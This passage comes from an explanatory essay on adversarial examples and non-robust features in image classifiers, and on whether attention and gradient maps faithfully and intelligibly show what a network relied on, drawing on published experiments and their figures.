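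This is good evidence that a network's weakness depends partly on what is in its training pictures. It is weaker evidence that the procedure removed all the non-robust features, because adversarial training on the original pictures still did far better under the larger changes (70.90 per cent against 21.85 per cent).

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The other main experiment does the reverse, leaving only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues took a training picture, such as one of a cat, and chose a class at random, such as "truck". They made a tiny adversarial change so that an ordinary network classified the picture as a truck, then labelled it "truck". A person would still see a cat with the wrong label, and most pictures in the collection look mislabelled in this way. They trained a new network only on these pictures, then tested it on the normal test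 set of unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

The network scored 63.3 per cent, though it should have done no better than guessing, which scores 10 per cent, if the adversarial changes were meaningless noise. On larger photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish, the same procedure gave 87.9 per cent. The changes that made the old network classify a cat as a truck therefore contained something that also occurs in real pictures of trucks.

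The adversarial change may have added a trace of a visible truck, which the new network could have learned from. Gabriel Goh found that this "robust feature leakage" could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment avoids this problem by assigning the wrong labels according to a fixed rule, so that every cat becomes a "deer" and every deer becomes a "dog". The visible features then predict the training labels perfectly well but predict the wrong class on the test, so a network that relied on them would label every cat in the test a deer. The network nevertheless got 43.7 per cent right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the ImageNet photographs, which it could do only if the non-robust features often outweighed the visible ones.

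Non-robust features could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since two networks trained on similar pictures probably learn some of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the wrongly labelled pictures, and found that the original adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures.

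I think the experiment with wrong labels is the stronger of the two main results, because it shows directly that a network can learn to classify real photographs from patterns too faint to change what people see. It doesn't show how much of an ordinary network's 95 per cent accuracy depends on such patterns, or that every adversarial example exploits them. Ilyas and colleagues say that adversarial examples may have other causes.

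### Do they work outside labelled training?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accepted that non-robust features help a network that learns from labels, but doubted that this makes them informative about the pictures. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in the training pictures of one class. A network can classify very accurately by looking for the pattern, even though the pattern has nothing to do with what the pictures show. They argued that a truly useful feature should help under several ways of learning.

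Li and colleagues therefore built stripped and non-robust collections as Ilyas and colleagues had, and used them to train networks with three methods that don't need labels. One method learns to match altered copies of the same picture, another fills in hidden patches, and the third removes added noise. A simple linear classifier then sorted the pictures into classes using what each network had learned. Li and colleagues divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with untouched pictures.

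Under its worst learning method, the collection of robust features reached 79 per cent of the normal accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the collection of non-robust features reached 31 per cent. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, robust features gave 88 per cent of the normal accuracy when the network learned from labels and 86 per cent when it learned by removing noise. Non-robust features gave 65 and 14 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

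This comparison is somewhat biased, because the researchers extracted all the features from networks trained with labels. This method selects patterns that are useful for labelled training, so it would be surprising if they transferred perfectly. But the robust features also came from networks trained with labels, and they transferred well, so this bias can't be the whole explanation.

The poor transfer counts against the idea that faint patterns reveal something deep about what a truck is, but it matters much less for explaining why a particular classifier gave a particular answer. A classifier trained on labels may well depend on a pattern that no other way of learning would pick up, and an accurate explanation of that classifier would have to include that pattern.

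### Adversarial examples that use no feature

Some adversarial examples seem to exploit nothing in the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "adversarial bugs" and describe them as blind spots of one set of parameters. To find these bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network with different random seeds and measured how much an adversarial change also shifted the copies' average output. A score of 1 means the change shifted that output as much as replacing an ordinary picture from one class with an ordinary picture from the other. A score near 0 means the change fooled the attacked network but hardly affected the copies.

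The share of bugs depended heavily on how large a change was allowed. When each colour value could change by at most 1 part in 255, about 64 per cent of the successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1, though only 23 per cent scored below 0.01. With a limit of 8 parts in 255, 0.2 per cent scored below 0.1. Exploiting a blind spot seems to take a smaller change than altering a feature, but when larger changes are allowed, the attack almost always alters features.

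Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiments with wrongly labelled pictures and got similar results, 62.0 per cent with random labels and 33.4 per cent with the fixed rule. Then they made adversarial changes designed not to change the copies' answers. Training on those pictures gave 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about what guessing would give. This supports the original interpretation, because a network learns to classify real pictures from changes that other networks respond to, but learns almost nothing from changes that fool only one network.

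Their measure assumes that networks trained with different seeds use much the same features. This seems reasonable for the convolutional image networks they used, but Madhyastha and Jain's text classifiers often gave most weight to different words when the seed changed. If only one network learned a genuine feature, the measure would make it look like a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when performance varies a lot between training runs.

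Their results also show that stripping the pictures made non-robust features less prominent but didn't remove them. Under attacks limited to 8 parts in 255, a network trained on stripped pictures was right only 2.0 per cent of the time, against 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network. Fewer than 10 per cent of the successful attacks on the first network scored below 0.1, so nearly all of them altered features that the copies used too, rather than exploiting bugs. The network had therefore learned non-robust features from the stripped pictures.

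### Whiskers and noses

Non-robust features may be so hard to remove partly because they often belong to the same thing as robust features. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) asked whether a non-robust feature responds to an artefact of how the images were collected or to a small part of something people would recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. A tiny change can disrupt either kind of feature, but only the second kind responds to part of the animal.

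To find out, they trained classifiers on wrongly labelled pictures, so that only non-robust features could help, and tested them on stripped pictures, in which only robust features were supposed to be useful. If the two sets of features were unrelated, the classifiers should have scored no better than chance. With random labels, the CIFAR-10 classifier scored between 21 and 23 per cent on pictures stripped with the help of adversarially trained networks, about twice the 10 per cent expected from guessing. In the stricter version, which used a fixed rule for the labels, it scored between 11 and 14 per cent. This was barely above chance, but visible features should have pulled the score below chance. The effect was clearer on the ImageNet photographs, where the classifier scored 22 to 24 per cent in the stricter version, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing.

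Springer and colleagues concluded that many non-robust features respond to fragments of meaningful patterns. Pictures stripped of non-robust features still contain some of them, which weakens their test because the classifiers may have recognised the remaining features. But Crawford and colleagues suspect that these features remain because robust features consist partly of non-robust ones, which would mean both findings have the same cause.

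If this is right, the contrast between features that people see and features that they don't is too sharp. A tiny change could disrupt a network's response to a cat's whiskers, and a person could still recognise the whiskers as part of a cat. The person would miss only the exact detail of the whiskers that the network's answer depends on.

### Superposition

A different explanation is that the weakness comes from how networks store features. *Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that partly overlap. The overlap does little harm when only a few features are active, but someone who slightly activates many features can make the small overlaps add up to a large false signal.

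For example, suppose 50 features each overlap with the "truck" feature by 0.1. If an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to "truck", but together they add 0.5. Small effects add up here as they did with the hundred weak clues, but these 50 features needn't have anything to do with trucks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks represented more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training, which trains networks to resist attacks, in turn led them to represent fewer features.

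The researchers couldn't control superposition or measure it directly in ResNet18, a real image network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that try to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

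On this account, an adversarial change that makes the network label a cat a "truck" activates a mixture of other features, each useful for something. A second network trained on these wrongly labelled pictures could learn those features and then apply them to ordinary pictures. Gorton and Lewis state this explanation only briefly and don't test it. They also concede that they can't say how much superposition contributes in a real network, because nobody can yet adjust it there and measure the effect on robustness.

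Which account is right matters for intelligibility. If the data contain predictive patterns that people can't see, the difficulty comes from the images themselves. If superposition is the main cause, each feature might be understandable on its own, and the adversarial change looks like noise only because it affects so many unrelated features at once.

The two accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. He used the same kind of small network, but made 70 of the 100 features weak, and therefore non-robust, by multiplying their values by 0.2. He made the other 30 strong by multiplying their values by 6. At all four levels of sparsity he tried, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features.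 The ordinary network dropped none at two of those levels.

The experiment's design explains much of this perfect result. When features are active a fifth of the time, the permitted attack can change the input by about 1.3 in total, whereas a weak feature never has a value above 0.2. The attack can be many times larger than any weak feature, so the network had little reason to keep these features. The network also reconstructs its input rather than predicting labels, so "non-robust" here just means "faint". Elimadi acknowledges both limits. The experiment shows that the two accounts can fit together in principle, but not that they do so in a network trained on photographs.

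### Can people really not perceive them?

The formal definition of non-robust features concerns small changes and doesn't mention perception. But in their abstract, Ilyas and colleagues describe these features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", and Heo and colleagues repeated this description more than the formula.

Suppose a picture and its changed version look identical to people, but a feature has opposite values in the two. Then people can't be perceiving the feature, because if they were, they would see a difference between the pictures. The argument is sound, but it depends on people being completely insensitive to the allowed changes. Tsipras and colleagues expect this to hold for small pixel changes, and point out that the right set of changes depends on the subject area.

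Without that assumption, a feature can be robust or intelligible without being both. The average of the hundred numbers is non-robust when shifts of 0.6 are allowed, but anyone can understand "add them up and divide by a hundred". The information in a QR code is robust, because small changes to the black and white squares don't alter what a phone reads from it, but hardly anyone could read the code by eye.

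Experiments can test whether people perceive non-robust features in pictures. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used 48 abstract patterns that an image network had confidently classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. They showed 200 people each pattern with two labels, the network's own and one taken at random from the other patterns, and asked which the network had given. People picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

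People also did fairly well on harder versions of the task. When they chose between the network's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", they tended to pick the top one for 71 per cent of the patterns. When they chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63 per cent of the patterns, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. The result held when the researchers didn't mention a machine and just asked "What is this?" People also matched eight pictures that looked like coloured television static to the network's labels more often than chance.

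Most of these pictures, however, are a poor test of whether people can perceive non-robust features. The "baseball" pattern, for example, has crossed red lines like a baseball's stitching, which are easy to see. Zhou and Firestone also tested handwritten digits altered to mislead a network, and for 73 per cent of them people guessed the network's wrong answer more often than chance. But the alterations covered up to 14 per cent of a picture's pixels and often crossed important parts of the digit. The experiments suggest that a network's mistakes are less strange than they look, but they don't show that people can perceive changes as faint as those in the wrongly labelled pictures.

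*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes even that conclusion. It reports that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and pictures. What agreement there was seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, made easier by the short list of possible answers. Five further experiments varied the pictures, the answers on offer, the method of making the adversarial images and the network's training data. With these factors controlled, agreement fell almost to chance. These results are compatible with the 74 per cent figure, but suggest that it depends on which wrong answer people could choose. For example, it is easier to call an orange-yellow blob a bagel when the alternative is a pinwheel than when it is another round, golden object.

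*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle changes to ordinary photographs, of the kind that can make a network mistake an elephant for a clock, also influence people. An earlier study by Elsayed and colleagues reported that altered pictures could fool people who saw them only briefly. If these findings are right, human vision is at least somewhat sensitive to such changes, and a feature's brittleness alone doesn't show that people can't perceive it.

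A feature's influence on people's guesses doesn't show that they understand it. A faint pattern may sway someone's choice between two labels even if they couldn't point to the pattern or describe it, given unlimited time. An intelligible explanation has to let people tell what the model used, and a slight influence on their guesses isn't enough for that. It would therefore be safer to describe non-robust features in photographs as "hard for people to identify" than as "impossible for people to perceive".

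### Real patterns and artefacts

A pattern that people can't identify might still be worth knowing about. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects non-robust features with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about predicting the future from the past. Goodman defined something as "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. We expect the next emerald to be green, but the observations alone don't explain why we should.

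W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped us to notice some similarities rather than others, because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us a reason to trust the patterns we find natural, but no reason to think they are the only ones that hold. A network without our evolutionary history might find others. Similarly, many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people.

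But a pattern can predict well without being a real property of the thing in the picture. You can use a lens flare to locate the light source, for example, but the flare comes from the camera's lens. Buckner calls such a pattern an artefact, and argues that researchers had framed the debate too narrowly as a choice between signal and random noise. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues make it hard to dismiss non-robust features as noise, but they don't show whether the features are closer to real properties, such as a bird's plumage, or to artefacts, such as lens flare.

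He suggests trying several different methods on the same data, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be a product of any one. Li and colleagues in effect ran such a test three years later, and non-robust features did badly. They do better when the methods differ only in network design or random seed, as the results on transfer between networks show. These results are roughly what we would expect if non-robust features were an artefact of learning from labels, but a real pattern that matters only for telling these particular classes apart could behave the same way.

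Buckner also proposes intervening on the feature to see whether anything else changes. Removing a lens flare from a photograph, for instance, doesn't move the sun. In the hospital example, the faint pattern in the scan might come from diseased tissue or from the way one make of scanner processes its images. Either could predict which of that hospital's patients will return within a month, but the scanner's pattern would be useless once the hospital replaced the machine.

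## Do non-robust features make attention maps unintelligible?

Heo and colleagues argued that networks learn features people can't perceive, so people can't understand the resulting explanations. This argument is incomplete for attention maps, because a map shows which parts of the input the network weighted, but not which features it used there. The effect of a non-robust feature on the map therefore depends on where the feature is in the input.

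### Where and what

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. A 224 by 224 pixel picture cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches has 196 patches, each containing 768 colour values. An attention map gives each patch only one weight, so a reader can't tell from the map which pattern in those 768 values mattered.

Suppose a network gives a weight of 0.8 to the patch with a dog's head and 0.1 to each of two background patches. The vector for each patch has two numbers, one for the visible outline of a dog and one for a faint pattern in the fur. Both numbers are 1 for the head and 0 for the background, so the weighted average c is (0.8, 0.8). The network uses only the outline if the parameters θ in the last layer are (1, 0), and only the faint pattern if they are (0, 1). The output θ · c is 0.8 and the attention map is the same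 in both cases.

Suppose a tiny change to the picture turns the faint pattern's number from 1 to −1 but leaves the attention weights unchanged. The first network's output is still 0.8, while the second's falls to −0.8. The maps still match, because they show the weights and the networks differ in θ.

A reader who sees dark shading on the head will probably assume that the network recognised the ears or the snout. That is wrong for the second network, even though the map shows the correct location. This mistake may be common. If Springer and colleagues are right that many non-robust features respond to fragments of meaningful patterns, such as part of a dog's nose, the shading will tend to fall on the animal. The map will then look sensible and give the reader no reason to suspect that the network depends on something else.

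The highlighted location is more informative when the unwanted cue is separate from the object. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) searched for the smallest set of pixels that preserves an image classifier's answer and its internal activations. For one picture of a dog, that set included the leash, which suggests that the classifier had learned a shortcut. In *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), adversarial changes to a single patch drew a vision transformer's attention to that patch and led to a wrong prediction, so the attention map showed the source of the error.

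### A cat with an elephant's skin

People can see some features clearly but don't rely on them to recognise things. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional networks and people on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Unlike people, the networks strongly favoured texture over shape. For example, when a style-transfer program gave a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9 per cent to Indian elephant, 26.4 per cent to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6 per cent to black swan, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

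An attention map wouldn't show whether a network had classified this picture by the cat's shape or the elephant's skin, since the two cover largely the same patches. Anyone would understand the explanation "it went by the wrinkled grey skin", so the difficulty comes from the map, which leaves that feature out.

Texture and non-robust features partly overlap. *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) cites Zhang and Zhu's finding that adversarially trained convolutional networks rely on overall shape, while ordinary ones focus more on textures, which small changes disrupt more easily. The preference for texture isn't built into the networks, though, because Geirhos and Michaelis showed that ResNet-50 could learn to rely on shape from a stylised version of the same training pictures, in which texture was no longer a good guide to the label.

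### Clearer gradients

Most of the evidence that removing non-robust features makes explanations clearer concerns gradients, not attention weights. A gradient map scores each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image separately, so it can show patterns within a patch, while an attention map has only one weight per patch.

Tsipras and colleagues plotted gradients for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with no processing except scaling and clipping. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice. The researchers also made large changes to pictures in the direction that most increased the error. The altered pictures often looked like members of another class when the network was adversarially trained, but like noisy versions of the original when it was ordinary.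 Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory, and readers have to judge the results by eye.

Their simpler experiments suggest why the gradients change. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the output is the classifier's coefficients. A classifier trained normally to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s gave some weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, which would cover a gradient map with faint marks. Adversarial training removed the weight from pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold.

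Researchers call gradients that make sense to people *perceptually aligned*. According to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), the prevailing hypothesis is that robust classifiers have such gradients because they learn features closer to the ones people use. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju offered a more precise explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023).

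Most arrangements of coloured pixels look like static, and realistic pictures form a small subset of them. A slight change to a photograph can keep it realistic, for example by making a dog's ear a little longer, or make it unrealistic by adding speckle. We can split the gradient g into a part along the realistic directions, g₁, and a part along the unrealistic ones, g₂. The output's response to a small change u is about g · u. If the changes are random and equally likely in every direction, the share of the average squared response that comes from unrealistic changes is

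|g₂|² / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

If g₁ has length 3 and g₂ has length 4, the share is 16/25, or 64 per cent. If training shrinks g₂ to length 1, the share falls to 10 per cent, and the gradient mostly looks like a change from one realistic picture to another. A network therefore ignores unrealistic changes if and only if its gradient lies along the realistic directions.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this idea on networks trained with several methods for increasing robustness, including adversarial training. As robustness increased, the gradients at first became more like realistic changes to a picture. With still more robustness, the networks also stopped responding to realistic changes, and both this resemblance and the networks' accuracy fell. The researchers measured the resemblance by comparing the gradients with those of an image-generating model, using a similarity score known to match human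 judgements well. No people rated the gradients in these comparisons.

Making gradients clearer can reduce a network's accuracy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report that adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised classes. But *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that training against much smaller changes also gives aligned gradients, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training. The resulting networks don't resist attacks very well, but that may not matter to a designer who only wants clearer gradients.

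### What people make of the clearer maps

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps. The students saw three networks' maps for each of 20 pictures, half from CIFAR-10 and half from a set of small pictures of clothing. They didn't know which network had produced which map. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the network's decision and whether, based on the map, they trusted the classification.

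| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Enough information | Trust | Faithfulness on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 0.24 |

The third network slightly blurred its internal activations to make its gradients steadier. The faithfulness score measures how much accuracy drops when the researchers remove the pixels the map marks as most important, and a higher score is better.

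Adversarial training raised both ratings by about a point but barely changed the faithfulness score, which fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on the clothing pictures. The students also trusted the adversarially trained network's classifications more, although it was about ten percentage points less accurate on untouched pictures. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the network was also much harder to fool, but the students couldn't have learned either fact from the maps.

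These ratings measure plausibility. To test intelligibility, researchers could show people a map and ask them to predict the network's answer if, say, the leash were removed from the picture. Bhusal and colleagues didn't include such a task. The human studies in *Attention cannot be an Explanation* tested whether attention displays improved people's understanding of a model, and they didn't.

Comparisons with where people look are also less encouraging than the ratings. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) compared gradient maps with recordings of people's gaze on pictures of birds. The top 5 per cent of each map overlapped by 33.4 per cent without adversarial training, and by between 31.8 and 34.2 per cent with four different strengths of it. Two unrelated maps would overlap by only about 5 per cent, so the ordinary network was already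 responding to many of the areas that people looked at. Adversarial training may have changed the pattern within those areas without moving them.

In an earlier study, Das and colleagues (2016) compared networks' attention directly with people's. People sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer a question about it, and the attention of the question-answering networks of the time often fell on different parts. This mismatch shows that the networks' attention differed from people's, but not that people can't understand it. An attention map that highlights the leash would also differ from where most people look, but would be easy to understand. Agreement can be just as misleading, because a network that uses a faint pattern in a bird's feathers may match human gaze very well.

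### Attention after adversarial training

We can't infer what adversarial training does to attention weights from the results for gradients. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) compares last-layer attention maps from ordinary and adversarially trained versions of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. In the ordinary version, the maps from the six attention heads were mostly sparse and similar to one another. In the adversarially trained version, the heads concentrated on the object, and different heads covered different parts of it.

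Croce and Hein called the second set of maps "significantly more interpretable", and they found much the same with another type of vision transformer. But they judged this themselves from example pictures, and didn't measure interpretability with a score or ask a group of readers to assess it. The change they describe is also mainly in which parts of the image the maps highlight, and a map that covers a whole dog, part by part, still doesn't show whether the network used the dog's shape or its fur.

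*PatchGuard* (2025) reports a related change in vision transformers applied to brain scans. Attention in the last layer was spread over more patches in the adversarially trained model than in the ordinary one. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that sparse attention makes a network easier to attack. For example, changing one patch's value by 1 shifts the weighted average by 0.9 if that patch has a weight of 0.9, but by only 0.1 if ten patches each have a weight of 0.1. This example covers only an attack on a single patch, since changing every patch by 1 shifts the average by 1 in both cases.

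Adversarial training had the opposite effect on the gradients that Bhusal and colleagues studied, concentrating them on fewer pixels. The two studies used different networks and pictures, so they don't conflict, but they show why it is risky to infer adversarial training's effect on one kind of map from its effect on another.

Adversarial training can make an attention map harder to understand. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. In the ordinary model, attention in the first layer closely followed the outlines and textures of objects. After further training on adversarial examples, this attention moved to white or blank areas, often in the background.

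Nie and colleagues measured the change by comparing the first attention layer's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. On a scale where 1 means that the outputs point in exactly the same direction, the average similarity was 0.37 in the ordinary model and 0.95 in the adversarially trained one. The layer in the adversarially trained model therefore produced almost the same output whatever the image showed.

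This odd behaviour seems to help the model resist attacks. Nie and colleagues replaced parts of the ordinary model with the corresponding parts of the adversarially trained one, then measured its accuracy under attack on a set of photographs. Replacing only the stage that turns patches into vectors raised accuracy from 0 to 55.0 per cent, and replacing the first attention layer as well raised it to 80.7 per cent. They suggest that nearly white areas are a stable place for attention because small changes hardly affect them.

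Someone who saw only the map would probably think the model was mistaking the background for the object. The map correctly shows the first layer's attention, and the model depends less on fragile details than before, but a reader learns little about the picture from the map.

This result may be compatible with that of Croce and Hein, who looked at the last layer of a different model. Adversarial training might make attention maps clearer near the output but less informative near the input. If so, whether it improves an attention map depends on the layer displayed.

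### Maps that are unreadable for other reasons

Attention maps can also be hard to read for reasons unrelated to non-robust features. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) found that the attention heads of a vision transformer trained without labels often had vague or nearly identical maps. Averaged over many photographs, most heads' maps were concentrated on the centre of the image. Several other published models had artefacts in their maps, including patches that attracted attention regardless of their content.

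Nozawa and colleagues then trained the network with two additional objectives. They chose a random region of each picture, selected the heads that attended to it most, and trained the network so that its output from those heads matched the output for a crop of the region. They did the same for the area outside the region, using the picture with the region hidden. Afterwards, different heads specialised in different parts of the picture.

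The researchers also averaged the heads' maps to separate objects from their backgrounds. The overlap with the correct outlines rose from 63.7 to 67.3 per cent on one set of photographs and from 58.1 to 60.7 per cent on another, while classification became slightly less accurate. They did not use adversarial training, and neither objective targeted non-robust features. The original maps were therefore hard to read at least partly because of how training had divided the work among the heads.

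The number of weights is another obstacle. DeiT-S has 12 layers with 6 heads each, and every head computes weights between 197 vectors, one for each image patch and one for the classification. That makes about 2.8 million attention weights for one picture. Any readable display has to omit or average nearly all of them, and the choice of layer and head can determine whether it highlights a dog or a blank wall.

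Long texts cause a similar problem even with a single set of weights. If attention were spread evenly across a diabetes record of average length from Madhyastha and Jain's tests, each word would get about 0.05 per cent of it. Shading only the few words with the largest weights makes the map easier to read, but those words may account for only a small part of the total attention.

Srinivas and colleagues point out that if every part of an input carries information about the label, even the gradient of an ideal classifier will highlight the whole input. Likewise, an attention map with weight on every patch could accurately describe a network that uses the whole image.

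Whether a map is intelligible also depends on the reader. Suppose a network that predicts kidney failure puts most of its attention weight on a high creatinine level in a blood test. A kidney specialist knows that a high level suggests poor kidney function, but the patient may never have heard of creatinine. A sentence explaining what creatinine is would help the patient understand the map. Adversarial training wouldn't, because the feature is already medically sensible and a tiny change to the number wouldn't affect the prediction.

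## Do attention weights show what a model relied on?

A large attention weight on creatinine wouldn't prove that the kidney failure network's prediction depended on creatinine, even if the network had learned from plentiful, accurate records. In the small example with inputs A, B and C, the attention weights didn't match the inputs' influence on the output. Starting in 2019, several groups tested whether this also happens in trained networks.

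Most of these tests used networks with one attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder. The encoder processes the text in sequence, usually in both directions, updating a running memory and producing one vector for each word's position.

### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how important each word is, and that replacing them with different weights should change the prediction.

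They tested the first property by calculating Kendall's tau between the attention weights and gradient-based importance for every text. They did this for networks with a recurrent encoder and for simpler networks that turn each word into a vector without using its neighbours. The table gives a range where the average differed between the two predicted classes.

| Task | Tau, recurrent encoder | Tau, each word encoded alone |
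|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |

A tau of 0.37 means that the two rankings put a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings. Agreement with leave-one-out importance was similar or slightly weaker, with a tau of about 0.30 for the film reviews.

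This comparison favors the simpler networks because, as in the example with A, B and C, holding the weights fixed ties each gradient to its attention weight, so the two rankings are almost certain to be related. But the simpler networks' attention also agreed better with leave-one-out importance, by about 0.375 on average, and in that test the network recomputes its weights instead of holding them fixed.

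Jain and Wallace had conceded that many irrelevant words can lower tau, but argued that these words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Yet on average, those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either.

*Order in the Court* (2021) and *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) object to judging attention by its agreement with other methods for scoring importance. Those methods often disagree, so attention's poor agreement with one of them proves little without a known correct ranking. This problem is serious for transformers, where the disagreement was worst, but less so for Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks, where the two methods they compared attention with mostly agreed with each other.

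### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept a trained network's vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. First they randomly shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts, one word had a large weight, but shuffling barely changed the output.

For each text, they then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. The divergence was often close to its maximum of 0.69.

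One film review included the phrase "what a waste of time". The network gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention map highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so it is misleading to show people the first map as the reason.

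The network that predicted diabetes from hospital records was an exception, because moving its attention usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the records are very strong signs of the disease, and the prediction changes sharply when they get too little attention.

### Why a recurrent encoder breaks the link

The weight could probably move from "waste" to "was" because the encoder's running memory carried information about "waste" into the vector at "was". Jain and Wallace suspected this mixing was the main problem.

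A network might score each of the five words in "what a waste of time", with negative scores counting towards a negative review. If it encodes each word alone, "waste" might score −5 and the other words 0. If its encoder spreads information between words, "waste" might still score −5, but the other four positions might score −4. We can compare an attention map that puts 0.8 of the attention on "waste" with one that puts 0.8 on "what", where both put 0.05 on each remaining word.

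| Network | Probability of a positive review, 0.8 on "waste" | Probability of a positive review, 0.8 on "what" |
|---|---|---|
| Each word encoded alone | 0.018 | 0.438 |
| Information spread by the encoder | 0.008 | 0.017 |

The two maps have a divergence of 0.40. In the second network, swapping one for the other changes the probability by 0.009, which is within Jain and Wallace's limit. But "waste" is the only informative word in both networks, so the second network depends on it under either map. The map that highlights "what" just shows which position supplied the information.

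Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, showed that we can split any prediction of this kind into scores for each position. Because the attention weights sum to 1,

θ · c + b = Σᵢ αᵢ(θ · hᵢ + b)

where b is a constant that the network learns. The term in brackets is the score the network would give if all its attention were on position i. A weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest values, so if every position's score favours the same answer, no choice of weights can change that answer.

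They converted these scores into probabilities and found that in an ordinary network, most positions in an example sentence gave nearly the same probability as the final prediction. They then trained networks with a penalty for differences between the vector at each position and the vector for the word at that position, a method they call tying. The table compares the two kinds of network. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of a network's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

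| Task | Average probability at one position, ordinary | F1 points lost by shuffling, ordinary | Average probability at one position, tied | F1 points lost by shuffling, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.887 | 3.9 | 0.615 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.811 | 14.1 | 0.577 | 43.2 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.712 | 5.0 | 0.586 | 18.0 |
| Film reviews | 0.625 | 13.4 | 0.533 | 43.3 |
| Hospital records (anaemia) | 0.568 | 22.4 | 0.531 | 27.6 |

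A probability of 0.5 at a position means that the position favours neither answer. Tying moved the probability at the average position closer to 0.5, and shuffling the attention weights then reduced performance much more. Without shuffling, the tied networks performed almost as well as the ordinary ones, with F1 scores at most 1.2 points lower. Attention weights aren't always interchangeable in ordinary networks either, since shuffling them lowered the F1 score on the anaemia records by 22.4 points.

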